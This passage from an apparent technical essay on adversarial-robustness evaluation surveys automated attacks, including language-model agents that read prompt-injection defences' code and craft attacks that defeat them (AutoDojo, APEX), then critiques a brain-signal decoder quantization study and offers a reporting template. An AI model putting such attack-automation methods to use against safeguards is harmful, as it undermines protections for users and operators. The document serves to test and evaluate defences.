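The results improved within months. In the final version of the paper, from July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that the best single model broke 30% of the research defences. All the agents together broke 37% of the research defences and 87% of the simplified ones.

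These percentages are only a rough measure of an evaluation's quality. Suppose an adversarially trained network has 87% clean accuracy and is truly robust on 43% of images. It counts as broken, because 43% is less than half of 87%. If it were robust on 47%, no attack could break it by this definition. The highest possible score may therefore be well below 100%.

Most of the newer work concerns language models, especially prompt injection, where attackers hide instructions in text that a model reads. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, coding assistants read the code of three published defences, found their hidden prompts and assumptions, and wrote attacks that raised success rates by up to 50–60%. *AutoDojo* (2026) uses a language model to improve attacks over repeated attempts. Given the same budget as four earlier adaptive attacks, it did best against all but two defences, losing on one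 and tying on the other. Against the DataFilter defence, it succeeded 33.4% of the time, compared with 5.7% for the best earlier attack. Other agents, starting from a library of existing methods and working without human help, have designed new attack algorithms that outperform more than 30 earlier ones.

The claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated is therefore no longer true as stated. Agents now read a defence's code and change the attack to suit it, which had seemed to need a person. It is still true that no fixed attack works on every defence, which was the reason for the claim. As late as October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* found that expert humans still routinely beat automated attacks on language models.

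An agent's failure to break a defence also proves no more than any other failed attack. *APEX* (2026), which presents a defence of the same name, tried AutoDojo in one setting and found that it barely improved on the original attacks. The paper left the results out of its adaptive tests for that reason, but noted that other attacks or models might give different results. Publishing the numbers would have been more useful, because readers could then see how hard the defence had been tested and later testers would know what not to repeat.

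### The AERIAL study against these checks

Rehman and Shafique concluded in September 2026 that 8-bit rounding does not protect their brain-signal decoders. They attacked EEGNet and ShallowConvNet on recordings from nine people, using three random seeds. They ran PGD for 20 steps, with a step size of a quarter of the perturbation limit.

The attack passes the check on step count, since accuracy in the pilot was exactly 37.36% after 10, 20 and 50 steps. But accuracy under PGD was only about 23% on the full test set, so the pilot inputs were harder to attack than the rest, and a similar check on the full set would be more convincing. PGD was also at least as strong as FGSM at all four perturbation limits, although the difference on the full-precision EEGNet was always less than one percentage point. With perturbations this small, the network may be so close to linear that extra steps add little.

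The check on an undefended network is inconclusive. At the main limit of 0.005, even the full-precision networks kept accuracy well above zero under PGD, with ShallowConvNet at 42.39%. The limit may be too small for PGD to fool the networks more often. An attack with no limit would settle this, but Rehman and Shafique do not report one.

They ran no black-box attack. They also did not score each input by its worst attack, although they could have done this with their direct and transferred attacks by counting an input as safe only if it survived both. This could only have lowered the 8-bit network's accuracy, perhaps by very little because its gradients are so similar to the full-precision network's.

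The limit applies to signals that software has already filtered and standardized, so 0.005 has no physical unit. A reader can't tell from it how many microvolts an attacker would have to add at the electrodes, or whether such a signal would survive the filtering.

The hardware test is better than most studies' because Rehman and Shafique ran both clean and attacked inputs on a real device. For EEGNet, accuracy under PGD was 27.58% in simulation and 27.78% on the device. But this test used only one of the three seeds, and the device fell back to 32-bit arithmetic for some operations, including one of EEGNet's convolutions. The test confirms the simulation for mixed precision, but not for an integer-only network.

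None of these gaps seriously threatens the conclusion that rounding does not help. The attack did the same damage with and without rounding, and its examples transferred in both directions. A stronger attack would overturn the result only if it succeeded much more often on the full-precision network than on the 8-bit one. Using a weak attack mostly weakens the case that rounding helps, so the same evidence would not have been enough to show that the 8-bit network was robust.

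### A reporting template

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Claim | Which numbers the defence rounds, the bit width of every layer, and the full-precision network it should beat |
| Attacker | What the attacker knows, and the perturbation limit in the units of the real input |
| Attacks | Loss, steps, step size, restarts, stand-in for each rounding step, and draws per step if the defence is random |
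| Attack checks | Accuracy of the undefended network, accuracy with no limit, and the curve against steps |
| Rule check | Largest change in the saved integer inputs, measured by a separate script |
| Result | Clean accuracy, and the share of inputs that survive every attack, with the number of inputs and an interval |
| Comparison | The same figures for the full-precision network, under attacks with the same budget |
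| Hardware | Device, any layers it ran at higher precision, and how many successful attacks still worked on it |
| Failures | Every attack that did not help, with its settings and result |
| Files | Code, weights, saved adversarial examples and the result for each input |
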